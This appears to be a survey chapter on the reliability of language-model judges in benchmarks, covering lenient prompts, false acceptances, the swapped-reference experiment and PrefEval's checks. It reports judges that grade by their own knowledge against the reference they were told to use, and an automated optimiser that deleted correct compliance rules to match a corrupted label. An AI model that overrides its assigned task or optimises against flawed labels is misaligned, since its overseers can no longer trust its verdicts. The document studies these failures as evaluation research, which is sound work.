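False acceptances can distort a comparison between models more than false rejections do. In the MATH-500 test described earlier, which Gupta and Joshi take from Cai and colleagues, the rules had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances. The language-model verifier had a false rejection rate of 16.2% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%. Suppose that these rates apply both to a strong model that is right 70% of the time and to a weak one that is right 30% of the time. The rules would then score the models at about 63% and 27%, while the verifier would score them at about 69% and 49%. The true gap of 40 points would shrink to about 36 under the rules and about 20 under the verifier.

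| | True accuracy | Measured by rules | Measured by the model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 70% | 63% | 69% |
| Weak model | 30% | 27% | 49% |
| Difference | 40 points | 36 points | 20 points |

The model verifier gives the strong model almost the right score, but only because the correct answers it rejects nearly offset the wrong answers it accepts. The weak model gives more wrong answers, so false acceptances raise its score far more, which halves the measured difference between the two models.

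A judge can easily misgrade a partly correct list because most of the answer matches the reference. Xu and colleagues found one mistake in a sample of 200 responses, where both models had accepted an answer with a missing part. Deng and colleagues' judge most often erred by confusing "partially correct" with "correct", in both directions. It also often labeled irrelevant answers "partially correct", and was more lenient overall than the human graders.

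When Deng and colleagues added labels for partial credit, going from two labels to five, their judge's agreement with the human grades fell from 76% of answers to 57%, and its kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Checking each required item separately, as in the white blood cell example, avoids the need for these labels.

A judge that looks for the reference in an answer can also accept a hedged answer, such as "Tuesday or Wednesday" when the reference is "Tuesday". The judge in *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of assistants that search a user's files, accepts extra details if they don't conflict with the reference. That rule works for "Tuesday, after lunch", but it doesn't settle whether "or Wednesday" is a conflict, which the SimpleQA rule on alternatives would.

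Long answers can also get credit for their explanations. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory for models that read text and images, compared its judge with fixed rules on questions that rules could mark. The judge accepted answers that the rules rejected on 5.4% of items, and rejected answers that the rules accepted on 1.0%. Three systems that wrote long justifications fell out of the top ten when rules replaced the judge. Some of the difference may come from errors by the rules, which can miss a correct answer in a long justification.

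Judges can also accept vague answers such as "you bought a souvenir", because they don't contradict a reference like "a shell necklace". Some judges accept responses with no content.

### Judges told to be generous

Evaluators sometimes encourage false acceptances by telling the judge to grade generously. This has been common on LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether a chatbot can remember earlier conversations. It contains ten conversations of 19 to 32 sessions each, and researchers usually score answers to 1,540 questions about them.

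*Cognis* (2026) and *ERSkill* (2026) use nearly the same judge prompt, which *Cognis* adapted from the memory system Mem0. The prompt includes a warning that the candidate may be much longer than the reference, which is a sensible precaution against rejecting wordy answers. It also includes an instruction to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Read literally, this instruction would allow "a shell bracelet" when the reference is "a shell necklace".

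*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) tested LoCoMo's usual judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, on deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions, using the settings and prompts from published evaluations. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. But it accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic and missed every specific detail.

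The judge didn't follow the same-topic rule strictly, or it would also have accepted most of the wrong names and dates. It apparently still tended to reject answers that contradicted the reference, and a vague answer doesn't contradict it. Accepting vague answers favors a weak memory system that finds the right conversation but can't retrieve the fact. The audit doesn't show that 63% of wrong answers in published results passed, because real systems also make specific errors. A newer judge might be stricter, but the prompt would still encourage it to accept vague answers.

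*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), another LoCoMo study, scored the same answers by token F1 and with a GPT-4o-mini judge that accepted any answer whose key facts matched. The two scores differed by 27.5 points. Some of that gap must come from correct paraphrases that F1 penalizes, and some may come from wrong answers that the judge accepts, but only human grading could show how much comes from each.

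*A-TMA* (2026) included a small human check, in which a person graded 100 answers without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Llama 3.3 70B. Using three labels (correct, partially correct and incorrect), the person and the judge agreed on 72% of the 50 LoCoMo answers and 88% of the 50 answers from another dataset. Most disagreements were about relative dates and answers that named the right thing but left out a required qualifier.

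When *A-TMA* merged "correct" and "partially correct" into one label, agreement on all 100 answers rose from 80% to 93%, and kappa from 0.70 to 0.85. Agreement rose only because the merged label ignores disagreements over whether a partial answer is good enough, so the increase doesn't show that the judge is more reliable. An evaluator who uses the merged label should report the result as the share of answers that were at least partly correct.

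A judge can allow different wording without allowing factual errors. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes its LoCoMo judge as lenient about length, paraphrase and date format. The judge also accepts a refusal to answer if the reference says the conversation doesn't contain the information, but none of these allowances makes a vague answer correct.

### Strict and lenient instructions

Some prompt writers try to control a judge's strictness by giving it a persona. The strict persona in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, is a highly critical academic reviewer who should lower the score when uncertain. The lenient one is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and goes easy on minor errors of fact or grammar. Both are too broad for checking answers against a reference. The supportive teacher would forgive a misspelled name, which is usually right, but might also forgive a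 date that is off by one day.

Detailed grading rules can make a judge stricter without a persona. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, most of them from 2026, with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge received the question, the reference and the candidate answer for 600 items from Humanity's Last Exam. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, so they made far fewer mistakes than the verifier in the MATH-500 test.

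With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were false acceptances. The longest prompt, which added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples, reduced that share to 52.4%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the longer prompt mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections. At the average error rate, a judge would make about 21 mistakes on the 600 items. With the short prompt, roughly 17 of them would be false acceptances and 4 false rejections, making the score about two percentage points too high. With the long prompt, the split would be about 11 to 10, and the score would be almost right.

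The choice of model mattered even more. On 124 of the items, at least 90% of the designs, but not all, gave the same verdict. Every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash on these items was a false acceptance, while every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection. Another Gemini model had written the candidate answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more lenient toward them. Reasoning effort made no clear difference to accuracy or leniency.

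The real error rate in this study may be higher than 3.5%, because the judges' own verdicts were used to set the standard they were scored against. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, and they settled only the other 47 items by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as correct.

### How a looser rule helps one answer and admits another

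Deciding how strictly to check details is hard because a rule that works for one answer can fail for another. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Which medicine did my doctor put me on?" and the reference is "amoxicillin, 500 mg". The answer "amoxicillin" is correct, since the user didn't ask for the dose. "An antibiotic" is true but doesn't identify the medicine. "Amoxicillin, 250 mg" should be rejected because it gives the wrong dose.

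| Rule | "amoxicillin" | "an antibiotic" | "amoxicillin, 250 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer must include every detail in the reference | reject | reject | reject |
| The answer may leave out details but must not contradict the reference | accept | accept | reject |
| The answer must be on the same topic | accept | accept | accept |
| The answer must name the medicine; the dose is optional but must be right if given | accept | reject | reject |

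Under the second rule, unlike the first, the grader accepts the correct answer "amoxicillin", but it also accepts the wrong answer "an antibiotic". No general rule about how much detail an answer may omit will accept one and reject the other, because both leave something out and neither contradicts the reference. The last rule works because it specifies which fact the question requires. An evaluator can put that requirement in the question's grading note.

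Setting a numerical tolerance involves the same choice. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, lets its judge accept numbers within 1% of the reference. The main finding held under two stricter tolerances, but some models' ranks changed with the tolerance.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off on 250 mathematics problems that Xu and colleagues had collected because the answers are hard to check. Three models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. The paper compares several checkers with a reward model, which scores each response without seeing the reference. An evaluator can make the reward model stricter by raising the passing score.

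| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules in the Verl library | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify used directly | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify as used in Verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Ma and colleagues' trained verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |
| Reward model, pass mark 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, pass mark 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
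| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |

Lowering the reward model's pass mark from 7 to 1 made it accept many correct answers it had previously rejected, but also raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 18.1% to 46.4%. Switching to a different checker can work better than changing the pass mark. Math-Verify as used in Verl accepted more correct answers than the reward model did with a pass mark of 7, and accepted no wrong ones.

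The problems came from a collection of unusually difficult cases, so results should be better on an ordinary benchmark. The results also depend on the kind of wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite another test in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of artificially altered wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An evaluator should therefore test a checker on real answers from the models being compared.

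### Finding the cause and repairing it

Evaluators can usually find the cause by reading samples of both rejected and accepted answers. If they read only rejections, they won't notice when the judge is too generous. They can also run the judge several times and read the answers on which its verdicts differ. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer. With two labels, requiring more agreement between runs raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but reduced the share of answers it graded from 98.2% to 85.6%, and people would have to grade the rest. Repeated runs won't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, so the test should also include a few deliberately vague and incomplete answers.

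| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers differ from the reference only in spacing or a final full stop | The program compares text too literally | Remove punctuation and line breaks from the end of each answer before comparing |
| Fractions, intervals or formulas fail in one form and pass in another | The checker has no rule for the conversion | Use a mathematics checker first, then a model for the answers it rejects |
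| Correct numbers fail without a unit or with different rounding | The instructions don't cover units or precision | Put the unit and the accepted range in the reference |
| The right person or place fails under another name | The reference lacks an alias | Add the alias and regrade all the answers |
| Unusual but accurate paraphrases fail | The judge is too weak or can't see the question | Supply the question, or send rejections to a stronger judge |
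| One model scores far below expectations, often with blank answers | Extraction fails on that model's format | Read the raw responses and use a model to extract the answers |
| Many zeros have no explanation | The program can't read the judge's reply, or the request failed | Save every reply, retry failures and count them separately from wrong answers |
| Incomplete lists pass | The judge stops at a partial match | List the required items and check each one |
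| "X or Y" passes when only X is right | The instructions allow extra content but don't mention alternatives | State that an answer must settle on one option |
| Vague answers pass | The prompt asks only for the same topic or for no contradiction | State the fact that each answer must contain |
| Long explanations pass with a wrong conclusion | The judge gives credit for the reasoning | Extract the final answer and compare only that |
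| Two judges with similar accuracy give different scores | One accepts too much and the other rejects too much | Measure both kinds of error and have a person settle the disagreements |

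## When the judge's own knowledge contradicts the reference

If a judge learned a different answer in training, it may reject an answer that repeats the reference word for word. Suppose the reference names a prime minister who took office last month, and the judge's training data ended a year ago. A candidate answer with the new name matches the reference but contradicts what the judge learned. In an experiment published in January 2026, Lee and colleagues measured how often a judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference in such cases.

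### The swapped-reference experiment

They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. They then prepared each question in four steps.

1. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a person replaces a person and a number replaces a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a wrong answer that somebody might really give.
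2. They kept the new reference only if all thirteen judges in the study considered it wrong.
3. A model wrote two candidate answers as full sentences, one agreeing with each reference.
4. They paired each reference with each candidate, which gives four combinations, and people checked the results.

The judges graded every combination with the SimpleQA prompt. One question asks how many University of California schools there are. A random swap changed its reference from 10 to 126.

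| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict | Verdict from the judge's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "There are 10" | correct | correct |
| 10 | "There are 126" | incorrect | incorrect |
| 126 | "There are 126" | correct | incorrect |
| 126 | "There are 10" | incorrect | correct |

With N questions, a judge gives 2N verdicts under the original references and 2N under the swapped ones. Lee and colleagues calculate its accuracy separately for each and subtract:

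ACC_o = right verdicts under original references / 2N

ACC_s = right verdicts under swapped references / 2N

gap = ACC_o − ACC_s

A judge that only compares the candidate answer with the reference gets all four combinations right, so its gap is 0. A judge that ignores the reference gets the first two right and the last two wrong, for a gap of 100 points. A judge that treats 126 as a mistake in the answer key and rejects both candidates is right about "10" and wrong about "126", for a gap of 50 points.

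### How the judges did

In the random-swap test, every judge was at least 92% accurate on all four datasets when given the original references. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost when the reference changed. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
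| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
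| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Under random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. On NQ-Open, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 69.7%, and that of its reasoning version fell from 98.7% to 91.5%.

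GPT-4o's 49.8% is about what guessing would give, but its errors went mostly one way. The next table splits some judges' errors on SciQ into two kinds: rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference, and accepting the original answer, which no longer matched.

| Judge | Random: matching answers rejected | Random: original answers accepted | Plausible: matching answers rejected | Plausible: original answers accepted |
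|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.3% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.9% | 76.9% | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 7.3% | 76.0% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Under random swaps, GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, much like the judge that treats 126 as a mistake in the key. Qwen2.5 72B more often graded from its own knowledge. Across all thirteen judges, about 65% of errors on SciQ's random swaps came from rejecting an answer that matched the reference.

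Plausible swaps reversed the pattern, and about 71% of the errors on SciQ were acceptances of the original answer. Some of these errors had little to do with the judge's knowledge. Qwen2.5 72B also accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers when it had the original reference, so it was too lenient about similar answers. The gap allows for this leniency by subtracting one accuracy from the other.

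### Why judges overrule the reference

Lee and colleagues blame the knowledge a model acquires in training, and three further tests support them.

In the first, they asked each judge the questions directly. When a judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, while the original reference was "separationism". On NQ-Open the gap nearly disappeared, so swapping a reference does little harm unless the new one conflicts with the judge's own knowledge.

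This result is also mildly reassuring about ordinary grading, because a judge that has merely got a question wrong seems to accept the reference's correct answer fairly readily. The original references in this test all differed from the judge's own answer, yet the judges graded about as accurately with them as with their own answers.

In the second test, Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with the names of very famous or very obscure people, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The gap was much larger for famous names. A model has a good deal of knowledge about Dwayne Johnson, including the fact that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but it may have none that rules out an obscure name.

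The third test used FreshQA's labels. The gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that stay the same, probably because a model learns stable facts more firmly.

Stable facts could also explain why the gaps were largest on SciQ, but the design of the random swaps probably contributed. A random swap on PopQA usually still gives a person as the answer to a "who" question, while one on SciQ may give a scientific term that makes no sense as an answer.

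### Attempts to fix it with the prompt

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's instructions. First, they told it that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must grade by the reference alone. Second, they added worked examples with swapped references. Third, they asked for reasoning before the verdict, and fourth, they took a majority vote over several such runs. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

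| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Firmer instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Reasoning first, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 7.1 |

Firmer instructions narrowed the gap in every column but left most of it. Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible references but made it much wider for random swaps on SciQ. A judge that rejected everything would have a gap smaller than 66.2, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32% of the original answers against the swapped references.

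Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge in its written reasoning. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference had been changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the candidate answer matched the reference but that the right answer was Shere Khan, and marked the candidate incorrect. These cases can't show how often reasoning causes such errors, because Lee and colleagues picked only cases where it had.

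The original wording matters too. With the prompt that Kamalloo and colleagues used in 2023, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ's random swaps was 74.3 points.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied a similar conflict, between a model's knowledge and a passage it has to read. When they strengthened the instructions from "try to" to "must", Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. These results suggest testing any firmer wording before relying on it. Repeating the passage several times made models rely on it more. Repeating the reference in a judge's prompt would be easy to try, although neither team tested it.

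Another option is to fine-tune judges on examples where the right verdict requires ignoring their own knowledge. Lee and colleagues propose this but didn't test it.

### Do stronger models escape?

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models still have the problem. That holds for the models they tested that answer without reasoning first. On NQ-Open, the gap was larger for Qwen2.5 32B than for 7B, and larger for Qwen3 30B than for 4B.

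The strongest reasoning models are an exception. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and it lost almost nothing on PopQA. Size also helped the Qwen3 reasoning models. The gap on SciQ was 40.0 points for the 4B version and 13.8 for the 30B version. The results for the 4B version and the GPT-4o prompts show that reasoning alone wasn't enough. A large model trained to reason seems usually able to compare an answer with the reference without its own knowledge interfering, while a model that only writes out its reasoning may abandon the right verdict in the process.

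There appears to be no published swapped-reference test of a 2026 model, so the evidence on current judges is indirect. The most worrying result comes from Sun and colleagues, who had GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, answer multiple-choice questions using only a given passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models might be worse judges, but GPT-5's small gap counts against that prediction. GPT-5.2 also wasn't acting as a judge, and comparing two short answers is probably easier than answering a question from a passage that seems false.

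Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 answers. Its average kappa with two human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the graders. Some of the disagreements came from GPT-4o's own knowledge.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge of answers about statistics computed from a collection of data on perovskite solar cells. No model could know these statistics from memory. Claude judged 99.4% of 4,530 answers correctly when it had the computed reference, but rejected 30.7% of the correct answers when it did not. This shows that a current judge can follow a reference it cannot check, which is easier than following one it has reason to think false.

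### Should a judge follow a reference it believes is false?

One could argue that GPT-4o behaved sensibly. If a teacher's answer key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, a good assistant would suspect a mistake and stop using the key. On this view, the experiment partly measures how well judges detect absurd references. The results partly support this view, because the gaps were much smaller when the false reference was plausible.

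Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's job was to compare the candidate with the reference, even if its own knowledge contradicted the reference. They made the references false on purpose to see which one the judge would use. The results with plausible swaps also answer part of the objection, because GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ when the false references were mistakes a person might make.

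The reply is weaker when the prompt doesn't make the judge's task clear. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) asks its judge, gpt-5.6-luna, whether an answer is both scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong, no answer can be both, so a judge that took the instruction literally would reject every answer, including the correct one.

An example from Sun and colleagues shows why people might reasonably disagree about what the judge should do. They rewrote a passage on toothache so that it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, then asked whether one can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was "Yes." The candidate answer also said yes and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That verdict is wrong if the judge's task is to check agreement with the reference, but plainly right if the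 task is to decide whether anybody should read the answer.

When measuring accuracy, there are good reasons to make the judge follow the reference even when it disagrees. A judge can be confident but wrong. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves and used their answer as a guide. This helped when their answer was right, but they did worse when it was wrong, because they could penalize correct answers for disagreeing with it. A judge that sometimes overrules the reference also applies two standards within one benchmark, and readers can't tell from the final score which standard decided which verdict.

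When the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it rejects correct answers. If a program acts on those verdicts, the damage can go beyond the score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise its score on checking contracts. The software that loaded the reviewers' decisions had reversed some of them, and the system deleted correct compliance rules to agree with one corrupted label.

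Judges also have less reason to follow the reference on long, open-ended tasks, where it is only one of the possible good answers. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how extra material, such as rubrics and reference answers, can bias judges on complex tasks.

For short factual questions, the judge should grade strictly by the reference and record possible errors in it separately. This keeps scores consistent and still makes use of the judge's knowledge.

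### When it matters in practice

In an ordinary benchmark, most references agree with what a strong judge knows, so the judge rarely overrules them. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) manually checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and used its own knowledge. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The judge accepted an answer saying that the two children have no names, although the reference was written for a different reading of the question. One case in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 17%.

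The effect on a score depends on how many references conflict with the judge's knowledge. If 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong but plausible, a loss of 22 points on those questions changes only about 1% of all verdicts.

Some tests use false references throughout, for example to check whether a model will follow an altered passage. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model that always matched the reference would score about 60% on SciQ's plausible swaps and 14% on its random swaps. With GPT-5, it would score about 99% or more on both. An older judge that doesn't reason is therefore a poor choice for such tests, even if it does well on ordinary questions.

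Facts that have changed since the judge's training are a milder problem, because judges rely less on their own knowledge when an answer changes often. The risk is probably greater for a fact that was stable for decades and then changed, such as the name of a country. Adding the date and a short explanation to the reference ("renamed in 2018; the old name is no longer correct") should make the judge less likely to think the reference is a mistake.

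Private and invented facts are safer still, because the judge has no competing answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) includes a question about who directed the "Stellenbrook Symposium" in 2003, apparently an invented event. Invented names work better here than false claims about real people.

### A separate flag for doubtful references

An evaluator can ask about the match and the reference in two separate calls, so that doubts about the reference don't affect the verdict. The wording might be:

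> **Match:** Given the question, does the candidate answer agree with the reference? Grade only by the reference, even if you think it is wrong.
>
> **Reference check:** Does the reference seem wrong, out of date or unsuitable as an answer to this question? Reply "no concern" or "doubtful", and give a reason.

The second call doesn't need the candidate answer, so it has to run only once per question, however many models are under test. If the reference for Australia's capital is "Sydney", the results would be:

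| Candidate answer | Match | Reference | Verdict after a person corrects the key to "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | correct | doubtful | incorrect |
| "Canberra" | incorrect | doubtful | correct |

Until somebody has reviewed the doubtful references, the evaluator can report the score with and without those questions.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a similar check, in which a model receives the question, the answer key and several sample responses, and labels the question valid or invalid before experts review it. In a trial on 100 GSM8K questions, the experts found about 30 invalid, but only about one of those had a wrong key. Nearly all the others had grading faults, so a label of invalid from the model is only a reason to look at the question.

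The reviewer needs evidence from outside the judge's memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) recommends trusting a match with the reference and looking up independent facts when the references don't settle the answer. Its judges wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

A simple program can also catch some cases where the judge has overruled the reference, such as when the reference and the candidate are both 126 but the judge marks the candidate "incorrect". *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* compares the judge's verdict with a check based on the reference's accepted aliases, and a second judge settles any disagreement. The second judge may have learned the same fact as the first, so a person should read a sample of these disagreements.

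## Judging a response against a user's stated preferences

A reference answer gives the judge content to look for in a response, while a stated preference mostly gives it things the response should avoid. PrefEval, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests whether responses respect such preferences, using cases like a visitor to New Orleans who dislikes jazz. It pairs 1,000 preferences with questions and uses Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, as the judge.

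### Choosing questions that a generic answer would fail

In PrefEval, a user reveals a preference, the conversation turns to unrelated subjects for up to about 100,000 tokens, and then the user asks a question to which a generic answer would probably violate that preference. One user who prefers vinyl to streaming asks for new albums. Another avoids silicones and asks for a makeup primer, which usually contains them.

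Zhao and colleagues selected the questions in five steps.

1. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote about 10,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics. For each pair, it explained why the question was hard to answer without breaking the preference.
2. Human labelers, with help from models, removed questions that contradicted the preference, questions that already agreed with it, and questions that lacked necessary information such as a location.
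3. Five models answered the questions without seeing the preferences. Pairs with more violations got priority.
4. A model rated how likely a generic answer was to break each preference, using 50 pairs rated by people as examples.
5. From the roughly 3,000 pairs that remained, the researchers picked about 50 per topic by hand.

The third step is the most worth copying because it measures how often a generic answer fails instead of guessing. Even so, some topics are easier to pass. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, six models from 2023 and 2024 passed 0% to 11% of the restaurant questions but 21% to 42% of the questions about pets. Some of the passes on pets were probably luck, since a cat or a dog is an ordinary suggestion that goes against few people's preferences.

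### Four checks and four kinds of error

The judge answers four yes/no questions about each response, in separate calls. It receives different information for each one.

| Check | Question for the judge | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Does the response recommend something the preference rules out? | Preference, question, response |
| Acknowledgement | Does the response mention any preference of the user's? | Question, response |
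| Misstatement | Does the response describe the preference wrongly? | Preference, and the sentence quoted by the acknowledgement check |
| Helpfulness | Does the response give relevant suggestions? | Question, response |

It makes sense to hide the preference from the acknowledgement check, because that check has to find any claim about the user in the response, true or false, and copy out the sentence for the misstatement check.

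The misstatement check is a form of answer matching, with the user's preference as the reference and the quoted sentence as the candidate, so it has the same difficulty with partial matches. Suppose the user has a phobia of birds and the response begins "Given your phobia". This doesn't contradict the preference, but it leaves out the birds. Under the prompt, the judge should accept a paraphrase that fully preserves the meaning and flag one that differs in meaning, so either verdict is defensible.

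A response gets one of four error labels, depending on the answers to the checks:

| Error | Violates | Acknowledges | Misstates | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-unaware violation | yes | no | – | yes |
| Hallucination violation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inconsistency violation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unhelpful response | no | either | – | no |

A response with no error passes, and the share that pass is the model's score.

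The misstatement check matters only when a response acknowledges a preference, so the four checks have twelve possible combinations of answers. Six are errors, and three are passes, in which the response is helpful and doesn't violate the preference. The table has no entry for the other three, in which a response both violates the preference and is judged unhelpful, such as "I'm sorry, I have no record of your preferences, but a cockatiel makes a lovely companion." Under the helpfulness prompt, a response that apologizes for a lack of memory fails even if it also makes suggestions. Read literally, the table assigns this response no error, so it would pass. Anyone who rebuilds the test should count every unhelpful response as an error, whether or not it also violates the preference.

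With that correction, the score depends on only two of the four checks. A response passes if it's helpful and doesn't violate the preference. The other two checks, for acknowledgement and misstatement, only help explain the failures. For example, "Since you're allergic to birds, I'd suggest a cat" passes even though the user has a phobia, not an allergy. An evaluator who needs only the score can skip the acknowledgement and misstatement checks, which halves the number of calls to the judge.

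### Five answers to a question about pets

One PrefEval user says "I have a phobia of birds" and later asks for a good, interactive pet for an apartment. The table shows the verdicts that five invented responses should get.

| Response | Violates | Acknowledges | Misstates | Helpful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A cockatiel. They're sociable and easy to train." | yes | no | – | yes | Preference-unaware violation |
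| "Since you love birds, try a parakeet." | yes | yes | yes | yes | Hallucination violation |
| "You mentioned a phobia of birds. A budgie is small and cheerful." | yes | yes | no | yes | Inconsistency violation |
| "I'm sorry, I don't have any memory of your preferences." | no | no | – | no | Unhelpful response |
| "A cat. Many are playful and happy indoors." | no | no | – | yes | Pass |

The first three responses all recommend a bird, but a developer would fix each one differently. The cockatiel response suggests that the model never used the preference. The parakeet response suggests that the model looked for a preference and made one up. The budgie response shows that the model found the right preference but didn't apply it.

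Zhao and colleagues' 2024 results show why this is useful. Without any prompting, most failures were of the first kind. After ten turns of other conversation, GPT-4o passed only 7% of the restaurant questions. A one-sentence reminder to take the earlier discussion into account raised this to 98%, so the model could find the preference all along but hadn't used it. Prompting methods also changed the mix of errors in other models, which then more often invented preferences or refused to answer.

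The cat suggestion passes, although a model that had never seen the preference could easily have made it. PrefEval's score therefore measures whether the response respects the preference, not whether the model was aware of it.

An evaluator can estimate how much of a score comes from luck by asking the same questions in conversations that never mention the preference. Let g be the share of these generic responses that pass, and p the share that pass when the conversation includes the preference. If the model uses the preference in a share a of cases, and always respects it when it does, then

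p = a + (1 − a)g

a = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If 30% of generic responses pass and the model scores 44%, a is (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.2, so the model used the preference in about a fifth of its responses. This estimate is too low if the model sometimes uses the preference and still breaks it, as in the response that recommended a budgie.

### A gap in the violation prompt

The violation check matters most to the score, but its instructions don't cover every case. The judge should answer "yes" if a recommendation contradicts the preference, the response gives no reason for it, and there is "no acknowledgment of the user's preference at all". It should answer "no" if the response acknowledges the preference and explains either why it includes the conflicting option or how to avoid the conflict. The judge has no instruction for a response that acknowledges the preference but explains neither,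 or for one that gives a reason for the conflicting recommendation but doesn't acknowledge the preference.

| A response recommends a bird and | Verdict under the prompt |
|---|---|
| neither mentions the phobia nor gives a reason | yes |
| mentions the phobia and gives a reason | no |
| mentions the phobia but gives no reason | not covered |
| gives a reason but doesn't mention the phobia | not covered |

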